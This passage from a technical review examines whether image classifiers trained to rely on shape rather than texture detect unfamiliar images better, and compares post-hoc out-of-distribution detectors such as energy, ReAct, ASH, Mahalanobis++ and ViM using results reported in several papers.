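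Texture alone can also produce high confidence. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tested a ResNet-50 on 362,880 artificial images of textures with no object in them. The network assigned over 25,000 of them, about 7%, to an object class with confidence at or near 100%. Some of the associations make sense, such as grids classified as window screens and waffled patterns as waffle irons.

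They also examined photographs of known objects that networks confidently misclassify, and report that over 90% have a texture that does not match the typical texture of the true class. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their method infers the texture from the network's own output, by finding which kind of texture image produces the most similar probabilities. If the network mistakes an object for a honeycomb, the method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture, whatever is in the picture. When ten people chose among four textures for ordinary photographs, they agreed with the method 61% of the time.

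Pure textures are not unusually hard to detect on average. Lin (2022) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in *WeShort*. With softmax confidence, the FPR95 was 66.1% on texture photographs and 71.6% on photographs of places. With the energy score, it was 52.3% and 65.4%. This is compatible with the toy example, because a texture with no counterpart among the known classes matches them in neither shape nor texture.

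Lin also altered the fine detail in both familiar and unfamiliar images. Halving the strength of the finest detail lowered the average FPR95 from 57.3% to 55.2%, while removing it entirely raised the rate to 59.1%. This detail therefore seems to contain both information that helps detection and information that hurts it. Fine detail includes sharp edges as well as texture, so the experiment does not separate the effect of shape from that of texture.

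### A network trained to suppress texture

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the second row of the table. The team, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built the Texture-Penalized Prototype Network, a ResNet-50 modified to rely less on texture without training on stylised images.

During training, each image stays clean or receives blur, speckle noise or a colour change. A side branch tries to work out from the features which of the four treatments the image received. Ordinary training would adjust the main network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the branch's error $L$. Gradient reversal flips the sign, so that the weights move in the direction that increases the error:

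$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\lambda\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The branch keeps learning to recognise the treatments while the main network learns to make them harder to recognise. The researchers expect this to suppress natural textures too, although the penalty concerns only blur, noise and colour.

The second change is that the network classifies images using five learned prototypes per class, each a list of numbers representing a typical part of an object. It compares the features at every image position with each prototype and averages over the best-matching half of the positions, which is meant to reduce the influence of the background.

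The researchers trained the network on 20,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and tested it on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. In 450 of these, both shape and texture belonged to the ten classes. In another 300, only the texture did, and the shape came from one of six other classes, such as dog or truck.

| Network | Shape answers, both cues known | Texture answers, both cues known | Texture answers, unknown shape |
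|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.11% | 55.11% | 70.33% |
| ResNet-50 with texture penalty only | 19.11% | 48.22% | 56.67% |
| Prototypes only | 16.22% | 62.76% | 73.40% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 33.78% | 39.78% | 54.67% |
| Texture-Penalized Prototype Network | 29.82% | 29.73% | 40.47% |

When the shape was unknown, the baseline ResNet-50 predicted the texture class for 70.33% of the images, and the new network did so for 40.47%. Neither component achieved this reduction alone. The figures for the complete network and for prototypes alone are averages of five training runs, while the others come from single runs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 99.06% to 98.16%.

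These results show which classes the network chose, but not how well it would detect unfamiliar images. All 300 shapes came from classes missing from the list, and the network had no option to reject an image, so it gave a wrong class even when the texture had not "fooled" it. The paper reports no AUROC, and the share of texture answers cannot replace one. A network could switch from the texture class to another class with equal confidence, and a detector would then miss just as many images. The similarities to the prototypes could serve as a detector score, but the researchers did not test this.

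Much of the change also came from weaker recognition of texture. Where both cues were known, texture answers fell by 25 percentage points but shape answers rose by only 11, and the rest went to classes that matched neither. Kim and colleagues warn that weaker texture recognition can improve a shape-bias ratio. They also found that style transfer can leave recognisable shapes in what should be pure texture, so some "texture" answers may be responses to those shapes.

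Another problem with the vision transformer comparison is that the six "unknown" shapes were not new to the model. It had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including dogs and trucks, and the researchers limited its answers to the ten classes.

The images left out of the test would also have been useful. According to the paper, 230 of the original 1,280 images were removed because their shape and texture belonged to the same class, but only 80 images fit that description in the original count. The other 150 probably have both cues from the six unknown classes, which corresponds to the last row of the toy table.

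The penalty could make a monitor worse at detecting blur, noise or colour changes, because it trains the network to remove the information that would reveal them.

### Images that no longer match in shape or texture

In the toy example, an input that is unfamiliar in both shape and texture always gets a low score, but this is not guaranteed in real networks. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested detectors on images altered until people could no longer recognise them, although the network kept its original answer with nearly 100% confidence. In a pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered images and 8% of the most heavily altered ones, though the second figure is based on only 12 judgements.

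Borji set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On a small ResNet, softmax confidence and the energy score flagged none of the altered images, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% to 50%. A detector that compares an image's features with their nearest neighbours in the training data flagged none, so using features was not enough by itself.

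Borji compared the edges and texture statistics of each altered image with those of the original, on scales where 1 means no change. At the third of five levels of alteration, texture similarity had fallen to 0.00 and edge similarity to 0.45. At the strongest level, edge similarity was 0.31. Yet the logits for the altered images still resembled those for familiar images, so the network must have responded to patterns that neither measure captures. A single weighting of shape against texture therefore cannot fully describe what the network uses. Because these images were deliberately constructed, they do not show how often natural images have the same effect.

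Borji expected a vision transformer to recognise more of the images made for the ResNet, because the images preserved edges better than texture and earlier studies had found that transformers rely more on shape. The transformer recognised fewer than a second convolutional network did, even after adjustment for the two models' accuracy on ordinary images. A classifier trained only on edge maps fell from 60% accuracy to 10.5%, about chance level for ten classes. The surviving edges apparently no longer formed recognisable objects, so even a classifier that relies on shape had little to use.

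## Do classifiers trained to rely on shape detect unfamiliar images better?

In the toy example, a classifier that relies on shape detects unknown objects with familiar textures but misses more unknown objects with familiar outlines. Whether detection improves overall has to be tested on real networks and images. In a small experiment, networks trained with shape labels usually detected unfamiliar photographs far better than networks trained with texture labels, but the comparison has a serious flaw. A much larger study of ImageNet networks found no advantage for those trained to rely more on shape.

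### The same images with shape or texture labels

Chung and Park, in *Shape Prior is Not All You Need* (2022), kept the training images the same and changed only the labels. They combined the photographs of CIFAR-10 with copies in the style of a painting, making one collection each for Mosaic Realism, Rococo and Neoplasticism. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each collection under three labelling schemes. Shape labels name only the object, which gives ten classes. Texture labels mark the image only as natural or artistic, which gives two. Combined labels, such as "truck, artistic", give 20.

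The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. The researchers tested both sets unaltered and repainted in the style used for training. They used the same existing detector throughout. The table gives the AUROC for the CIFAR-100 images.

| Unfamiliar images | Style in the training set | Shape labels | Texture labels | Combined labels |
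|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Mosaic Realism | 77.9% | 46.0% | 67.5% |
| Unaltered | Rococo | 80.7% | 55.6% | 76.5% |
| Unaltered | Neoplasticism | 70.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| Repainted | Mosaic Realism | 71.5% | 75.2% | 86.4% |
| Repainted | Rococo | 73.9% | 73.2% | 87.0% |
| Repainted | Neoplasticism | 71.5% | 61.0% | 75.3% |

On unaltered photographs, shape labels outperformed texture labels by 32, 25 and 4 percentage points. The gap was also large on unaltered images of house numbers, where texture labels gave an AUROC of 43.6% to 47.6%, which is worse than guessing.

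This result is weaker support for shape than it appears. The experiment compares a network that has learned to recognise objects with one that has not, so it cannot isolate the effect of relying on shape. The network with texture labels had a much easier task, and its label "natural" is correct for every unaltered photograph. Even a picture of an unknown animal therefore belongs to one of its known classes. The networks also differ in their number of classes, and Dietterich and Guyer found that extra classes alone can improve detection considerably.

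The comparison between shape labels and combined labels is fairer, since both require the network to recognise the ten objects. Shape labels gave the higher AUROC in four of the six tests with unaltered images. Both exceptions were in the Neoplasticism collection, where the network with combined labels also recognised the familiar objects more accurately (73.4% against 69.9%). Combined labels gave the higher AUROC in all six tests with repainted images. The network trained to recognise texture as well as shape was better at detecting unknown objects in a style it had seen during training.

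Chung and Park state in their abstract that combined labels improve detection, but they concede in their discussion that the labels did not always help. They suspect that the finer labels make the features fit the training images too closely. They report a single AUROC for each combination, with no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

It is also unclear how far each network relied on shape. Instead of the cue-conflict test, the researchers used a measure of their own, which searches a data set for pairs of images that match in one cue but not the other. For images $a$ and $b$, it compares the feature maps $F$, which record where each feature occurs, and the Gram matrices $G$, which ignore position:

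$$\text{shape score} = \frac{\lVert F^a - F^b \rVert}{\lVert G^a - G^b \rVert}$$

For each image, the partner with the lowest score should have a similar shape but a different texture, and the partner with the highest score should have a similar texture but a different shape. The method then estimates how much information the network's features share across each kind of pair. A network counts as texture-biased if its features share more information across the pairs with similar textures than across the pairs with similar shapes.

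By this measure, two of the three networks with shape labels were strongly texture-biased, with texture scores of 0.96 and 0.95 and shape scores of 0.17 and 0.05. The Rococo network scored 0.9959 for shape and 0.8498 for texture, but an earlier example in the paper has these figures swapped, so one of the two versions may be a mistake. Contrary to the paper's claim, combined labels did not produce the best balance. In every collection, one of the other two networks had a smaller gap between its shape and texture scores.

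The bias scores are doubtful. They are based on mutual information, which cannot be negative, yet some of the reported values are negative, and the method drops the minus sign. The labels are better evidence of what the networks had to learn than these scores are.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods, including adversarial training, many kinds of image alteration and recipes designed for maximum accuracy. None of the networks was optimised for OOD detection.

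The researchers tested each network with 21 post-hoc detectors, each on eight sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 168 tests per network. All eight sets represent semantic shift. Two closely resemble the ImageNet classes. Three are less similar: photographs of plants, pictures of textures, and a varied collection of objects. Two consist of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the last contains artificial images designed to test specific weaknesses, such as sensor failures. The researchers retuned any adjustable detector settings because the defaults usually suit an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

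The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists the averages for every network. Six of them had training that changed the role of shape or texture:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (baseline) | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.22% | 84.65% | 47.16% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 76.74% | 88.62% | 44.79% |
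| Stylised and ordinary images, then ordinary ones | 74.68% | 88.34% | 43.96% |
| Trained towards shape | 76.31% | 88.26% | 44.72% |
| Trained towards texture | 75.31% | 89.03% | 41.51% |
| Trained towards a balance of both | 76.92% | 87.72% | 46.02% |

None of the networks trained to rely on shape beat the baseline on AUROC or FPR95. The network trained to rely on texture came closest to the baseline on AUROC and slightly beat it on FPR95.

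Two of the row labels in the table are probably swapped. Geirhos and colleagues reported an accuracy of 74.59% after training on stylised and ordinary images together, and 76.72% after further training on ordinary images. The table lists almost the same accuracies, but with the labels reversed. This does not affect the conclusion, since both networks scored slightly below the baseline.

The supplement also lists a network called StyleAugment, which is probably the network in the fourth row under another name, so it does not count as further evidence. The two have the same accuracy (74.68%) and the same score for how well confidence matches accuracy, and the paper credits both to Geirhos and colleagues. StyleAugment's mean AUROC (88.35%) and mean FPR95 (43.92%) are also nearly identical to those in the fourth row.

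### How much the small differences mean

The collection contains one trained network per recipe, so it does not show how much repeating the training would change the results. The supplement gives a standard deviation of about 10 points for most of the mean AUROCs in the table, but this measures the spread across detectors and image sets. Every network went through the same 168 tests, so a difference of half a point could be consistent across them despite the wide spread, but the averages alone do not show whether it is.

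Four other networks in the collection give a rough idea of how much variation to expect. They come from an adversarial training series and were trained with maximum pixel changes of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, compared with 5 for the strongest network in the series. A limit of 0 is ordinary training and the other three limits are tiny, but the mean AUROCs still varied, at 88.90%, 88.50%, 88.37% and 88.86% respectively, as did the mean FPR95s, at 42.27%, 44.42%, 44.96% and 42.97%. Neither measure rises or falls steadily with the limit, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

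By that standard, the network trained towards shape is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. Its FPR95 of 44.72% lies within the range of these four networks, and its AUROC is 0.11 points below their lowest. The network trained towards a balance of both cues did slightly worse than all four. Only the network trained exclusively on stylised images had an AUROC several points below theirs.

*BiasBed* (2023), a testbed for training methods that reduce texture bias, includes formal hypothesis tests because such methods are hard to compare meaningfully. A similar test of how well they detect unfamiliar images would require training each method several times.

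The baseline may also have an advantage unrelated to shape. Only two of the other 55 networks had a higher mean AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues found that several detectors gave their best or nearly best results on the baseline, and they suspect that researchers developed these detectors on networks of this kind. A network with different features could then score lower because the detectors do not suit it, even if its features separate familiar from unfamiliar images equally well.

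Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If a classifier trained to rely on shape detected more unknown objects with familiar textures but missed more with familiar outlines, its mean AUROC might hardly change. The eight image sets differ in how closely they resemble ImageNet, but they do not separate unknown objects that share textures with known ones from those that share outlines.

### The part played by accuracy

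The network trained only on stylised images misclassified 40% of ordinary test images, compared with 24% for the baseline. This affects detection because many detectors give low scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC when the familiar images include only correctly classified ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC when they include only misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is then

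$$\text{AUROC} = a \, A_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \, A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Using softmax confidence, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones of 90.72% when the familiar images are correctly classified and 67.70% when they are misclassified. If those two values stayed fixed, a fall in accuracy from 76.19% to 60.22% would reduce the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 81.6%. The network would appear worse at detection even though neither group had become harder to separate from unfamiliar images.

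Across all 21 detectors, AUROC averages about 10 points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. With a gap of that size, the stylised network's lower accuracy would explain about 1.6 of the 4.4 points by which its AUROC fell short of the baseline. Something else about its training probably caused the rest.

Networks with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how well they detect unfamiliar images. One adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 62.86%, slightly above the stylised network's, but its mean AUROC was almost five points lower, at 79.85%. Its mean FPR95 was 65.71%, compared with 47.16% for the stylised network.

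Over the whole collection, detection first improves with accuracy and then declines. Krumpl and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline's accuracy and −0.08 for those at or above it. Across all networks it was 0.04, because the two trends nearly cancel out. Earlier studies had often reported that more accurate classifiers detect unfamiliar images better, but according to Krumpl and colleagues, those studies often compared different architectures or used only a few detectors.

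### Training choices with larger effects

Among classifiers more accurate than the baseline, accuracy and detection are only weakly correlated overall, but some training recipes that improve accuracy greatly reduce detection. These recipes affect detection far more than training classifiers to rely on shape does.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix: combines several altered versions of an image | 77.63% | 89.72% | 40.78% |
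| MixUp: blends two images and their labels | 77.55% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| CutMix: pastes part of one image into another | 78.62% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| TorchVision 2: a recipe that includes MixUp and CutMix | 80.92% | 74.33% | 62.90% |
| Adversarial training, lowest AUROC in the collection | 54.55% | 70.62% | 73.24% |

The TorchVision 2 network is almost five percentage points more accurate than the baseline, but its mean AUROC is nearly 15 points lower. The mean AUROC of the network trained to rely on shape is 0.8 points lower than the baseline's. Accuracy cannot account for the whole difference, because AugMix and MixUp produced almost equally accurate networks whose AUROCs differ by more than five points.

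Krumpl and colleagues examined the features to find out why. The baseline's feature vectors were on average almost three times as long as the TorchVision 2 network's and had more than four times the total variance. Training with MixUp, CutMix or TorchVision 2 also narrowed the range of the highest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. On the photographs of plants, a detector that uses the highest logit had an FPR95 of 30.62% with the baseline, 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with TorchVision 2.

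The loss was even greater for ReAct, a detector that limits unusually strong features before it computes a score. Its FPR95 was 16.75% with the baseline and 88.55% with TorchVision 2. If a team using ReAct replaced its ordinary ResNet-50 with the more accurate version and still accepted 95% of familiar images, it would miss almost nine in ten of these photographs instead of about one in six.

Training also affected results for images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, results often varied most between networks for handwritten digits, clothing and artificial images. The weighting of shape against texture, at least as the toy example represents it, cannot explain this, because an input that is strange in both gets the same low score whatever the classifier relies on.

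### Measured shape bias and detection

Krumpl and colleagues adapted their networks from a collection in which Gavrikov and Keuper had measured shape bias with the cue-conflict test, and did not measure it themselves. Shape bias was 21% for the baseline and 81% for the network trained only on stylised images. The latter's mean AUROC was 4.4 points lower, so a much higher shape bias did not improve average detection.

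Strong texture bias did not lead to good detection either. The most texture-biased network in the collection had a shape bias of 13% and a mean AUROC of 79.07%. The TorchVision 2 network had a shape bias of 17%, close to the baseline's, but its AUROC was far lower than the baseline's. Poor detection therefore occurs in networks with high, low and near-baseline shape bias.

Adversarial training gives similar results. It can raise shape bias considerably on the cue-conflict test, but detection got worse as the limit on pixel changes increased. In the series described above, the mean AUROC was 87.90% for a limit of 0.25, 85.99% for 1, 79.85% for 3 and 74.45% for 5. Accuracy also fell over the same range, from 74.15% to 56.15%, so these results are not evidence that shape bias itself harms detection.

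The collection cannot fully separate the effect of shape bias from that of accuracy, because accuracy in these networks falls as shape bias rises. A cleaner test would compare networks with equal accuracy and different shape bias, and would leave out MixUp, CutMix and similar methods that change the logits for other reasons. The networks trained towards shape and towards texture come closest to this, with accuracies of 76.31% and 75.31% respectively. The texture-trained network's AUROC is 0.8 points higher, which may be due to chance.

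### The pairing of network and detector

The effect of training towards shape may also depend on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. Other combinations and unexplained variation made up the rest. Without the two image sets closest to ImageNet, on which most detectors do badly, the pairing accounted for about a third.

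The averages in the supplement, taken over 21 detectors, could therefore hide a benefit for some of them. If a network trained to rely on shape worked well with one detector and poorly with another, the average might change only slightly.

Some detectors depended much less on how the network was trained. The AUROC of the detector based on Gram matrices was on average only 1.7 points lower than with the baseline. Its result was almost the same for correctly classified familiar images (89.67%) as for misclassified ones (89.66%), so the accuracy effect described above hardly applies to it. This detector uses the same kind of statistics that style transfer uses to represent texture, taken from several layers. Texture information can evidently help detection even when it is a poor guide to an image's class.

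There is less evidence on newer architectures. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, which were more accurate than the baseline ResNet-50 but did not detect unfamiliar images better. The transformers were not trained to rely more on shape, so these results do not show how such training would affect a transformer's ability to detect unfamiliar images.

Neither Chung and Park nor Krumpl and colleagues used medical or driving images, and results from object photographs may not carry over to them.

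## Detectors that read a trained classifier's outputs and features

A training method's effect on detection depends partly on the detector, because post-hoc detectors use different parts of the network. Some use only the logits, while others compare an image's features, from the last layer or several layers, with those of the training images. None of them can use information that the network has discarded.

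### Scores from the logits

The usual baseline is softmax confidence. Two alternatives skip the conversion to probabilities. The maximum logit is simply the highest raw score, and the energy score combines all the logits:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c z_c, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier gives one image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another the logits (4, −4, −5). The second set is the first with 6 subtracted from every logit, so the top softmax probability is 0.9995 for both. The energy scores are 10.0005 and 4.0005, almost equal to the maximum logits of 10 and 4. If the second image has low logits because it lacks the features of every known class, energy can separate it from the first image even though their softmax probabilities are identical.

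The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Softmax therefore removes the overall level of the logits, which the other two scores measure.

When several classes have similarly high logits, energy rises above the maximum logit while softmax confidence falls. For the logits (10, 10, 10), the maximum is 10, the energy is 11.1 and the softmax confidence is 33%. An image that could equally be any of three known animals is therefore uncertain by softmax but highly familiar by energy, so energy is poor at finding misclassified familiar images.

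ODIN keeps the softmax probability but changes how the detector computes it. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$p_c(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\Big)$$

The score is the top probability for the shifted image $\tilde{x}$. A high temperature gives more influence to classes other than the runner-up. At $T = 1$, the logits (8, 0, 0) score slightly higher than (20, 13, 0), with top probabilities of 0.9993 and 0.9991. At $T = 10$, they score lower, with 0.53 against 0.61. The pixel shift helps if it raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Temperature alone cannot separate (10, 2, 1) from (4, −4, −5), because subtracting 6 from each of the first logits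 gives the second, and subtracting a constant from all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged at any temperature.

In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) compared these scores on a DenseNet convolutional network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. FPR95 was 80.1% for softmax, 68.5% for energy and 58.1% for ODIN.

Energy does not outperform softmax on every network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images. The average FPR95 was 53.0% for energy and 52.7% for softmax, but the two methods differed widely on some networks. One version of ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, was pretrained on a larger image collection and had an FPR95 of 27.2% with energy and 36.5% with softmax. Without this pretraining, the same architecture had an FPR95 of 70.8% with energy and 58.8% with softmax.

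### Editing the features before scoring

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change an image's features and then usually compute the energy score from the new logits. They are based on the idea that an unfamiliar image's high logit often comes from a few unusually strong features, while a familiar image activates many features more evenly.

ReAct clips every feature at a fixed ceiling, usually set above most feature values in the training data. ASH sets an image's weaker features to zero and, in its most common version, multiplies the rest by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the strongest ones. This ratio is larger when the total is spread more evenly across features. SCALE uses the same multiplier but keeps all the features.

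The table shows the effect on two invented images with four features each and class weights of 1, so the logit is the sum of the features. "Strongest" means the top half.

| Edit | Logit for even features (3, 3, 3, 3) | Logit for one dominant feature (9, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| ReAct with a ceiling of 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Removing the weaker half only | 6 | 10 |
| ASH: removing the weaker half, then scaling | 44 | 33 |
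| SCALE: scaling only | 89 | 40 |

In this example, the scaling separates the images and the pruning works against it.

The edits can help a great deal on small photographs. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-100, ReAct lowered FPR95 to 62.3%, ASH to 41.4%, and their own method to 23.2%. Their method sets to zero the 5% of features to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive. It finds these features from the logit's gradient and uses the same gradient to estimate the new logits, which avoids a second pass through the later layers.

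On the 44 ImageNet networks, by contrast, ASH had an average FPR95 of 90.7%. On more than half of them it did worse than random guessing, which would give 95%. But on a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning (which pulls images of the same class together in feature space), it had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods tested, at 40.6%. ASH probably fails on other networks partly because it suits those whose features are never negative, as after a ReLU. Many newer architectures have both positive and negative features, which cancel in the sums ASH uses to measure activity.

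### Training recipes that shrink the largest logits

Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because ASH also fails on some versions of ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues found that the more accurate TorchVision 2 version was much worse for detection in general. Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, traced the cause by training a smaller ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes and adding one change from the newer version's training procedure at a time.

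Longer training, different weight decay (a penalty on large weights), averaging the weights over time, erasing random patches, and altering colours and geometry all had little effect on detection with the maximum logit. Label smoothing and MixUp, which blends images, made detection worse. These were the two techniques that alter the labels. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target probability, typically 10%, from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes.

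With ordinary labels, the training loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. With 10% label smoothing and 200 classes, the targets are 0.9005 for the correct class and 0.0005 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9005/0.0005), or about 7.5, and a larger gap increases the loss.

Xiong and colleagues show that detection gets worse when logits shrink by a larger proportion for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, a pattern they measured for both label smoothing and MixUp. For example, suppose a familiar image has a maximum logit of 10 and an unfamiliar one has 8. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 20%, the new values are 6 and 6.4, and the detector ranks them in the wrong order. Smaller logits would do no harm if they shrank equally for all images.

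Their remedy for existing networks, AugDelete, freezes the encoder and retrains only the last linear layer, without label smoothing or MixUp. Because the features no longer change, the network has to process each training image only once. The table compares the old and new ResNet-50, with AUROC first and FPR95 second. The NNGuide detector multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training images.

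| Detector | Old recipe | New recipe | New recipe with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.0% / 53.0% | 72.8% / 84.8% | 83.1% / 63.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% / 49.6% | 53.5% / 90.6% | 81.7% / 65.1% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% / 44.8% | 65.8% / 72.1% | 77.5% / 58.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6% / 52.5% | 79.9% / 55.1% | 79.9% / 55.1% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.3% |

AugDelete restores the maximum logit's AUROC and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, but FPR95 remains 10 points worse than with the old recipe. The nearest-neighbour detector uses only the features, so the new recipe barely affects it and retraining the last layer does not change it at all. AugDelete brings a large improvement with only 10% of the training images, and the benefit levels off at 20% to 30%.

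For networks trained from scratch, the same team proposes AugRevise. It drops label smoothing, adds a loss term that keeps the logits of real images above those of blended images, and then retrains the last layer with AugDelete. Compared with the old training recipe, AugRevise lowered FPR95 from 46.9% to 41.7% on the 200-class task and raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.7%.

### Distances in feature space

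The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features $h$ lie from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, relative to how much the features normally vary. It estimates the means and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, from the training images:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class is centred on (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are therefore 1 and 16. The detector scores the second point as far less typical of the class because training images hardly vary in that direction.

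The relative Mahalanobis score takes an image's squared distance from the nearest class and subtracts its squared distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all training images, whatever their class. For example, an image of a known class in odd lighting might have a squared distance of 16 from the nearest class and 15 from the overall Gaussian, while an unknown bird has squared distances of 16 and 6. Their relative scores are 1 and 10, although the ordinary score ranks them equally. Its inventors intended it for near-OOD images, which look ordinary overall but do not fit any one class.

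Both versions assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption, as the lengths of their feature vectors show. Vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions have nearly the same length, but in SwinV2, a vision transformer, the lengths varied strongly within and between classes. Images with short vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not, so the detector missed the unfamiliar ones. Single-coloured images, such as plain black ones, often produce short vectors, which explains why the detector can miss them.

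The fix, called Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance and before scoring. On a set of unfamiliar images that its makers had checked for known classes, this lowered SwinV2's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. The fix improved the average result on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose vector lengths already roughly matched what a Gaussian distribution predicts.

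A nearest-neighbour detector does not assume that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Its score is the negative distance to the $k$-th closest training image in feature space, usually after dividing each feature vector by its length. Suppose the images of one bird species form two clusters, perched and in flight. A Mahalanobis detector assigns its highest score at the class mean, which may lie in the empty space between the clusters. A nearest-neighbour detector assigns a low score there because no training image is close.

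ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the main directions in which training features vary and measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside them. This leftover part $r$, scaled by a constant $\alpha$ from the training data, acts as the logit of an additional "unfamiliar" class. Ranking images by the probability of that class is equivalent to using the score

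$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

Two images with an energy of 10 and scaled leftovers of 3 and 9 would have ViM scores of 7 and 1.

The next table gives each detector's average, best and worst FPR95 across the 44 ImageNet networks of Müller and Hein.

| Detector | Average | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.7% | 27.0% | 72.0% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 24.3% | 75.8% |
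| Energy | 53.0% | 22.6% | 95.9% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 22.4% | 99.6% |
| ASH | 90.7% | 40.6% | 99.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 25.8% | 77.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 19.7% | 95.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 20.4% | 70.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 17.7% | 52.5% |

Mahalanobis++ has the best average and the least severe worst case. The worst case matters to a team that cannot test its detector on every kind of unfamiliar image. The comparison comes from the method's inventors, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly confirm it. In their tests, Mahalanobis++ won most often on ImageNet. On smaller data sets, it rarely ranked among the best, even where it beat the ordinary version.

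In the comparison of 22 scores, the best type of score depended on the network. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best on near-OOD images, while scores that use distances or class boundaries in feature space performed relatively better as the images became less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on a reconstruction residual, as in ViM, were among the best at every level of similarity.

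They link these patterns to neural collapse, the tendency of features from the same class to gather around one point late in training. They use eight measurements of this collapse, taken from the training data alone, to shortlist detectors for a new network. When predictors fitted on one convolutional architecture were applied to another, the best detector on the shortlist closed 55% of the gap between the strongest fixed detector and the ideal choice for near-OOD images, and 80% for far-OOD images. On 47 ImageNet models, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

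### Texture statistics and earlier layers

The last layer before the logits holds the features most closely tied to the classes. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, check every layer for patterns that do not fit the predicted class. Their detector uses Gram matrices, which also define texture in style transfer.

At layer $l$, the network computes a map for each feature, showing how strongly the feature responds at each position. With one row of the matrix $F_l$ per feature and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

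$$G_l = F_l F_l^\top$$

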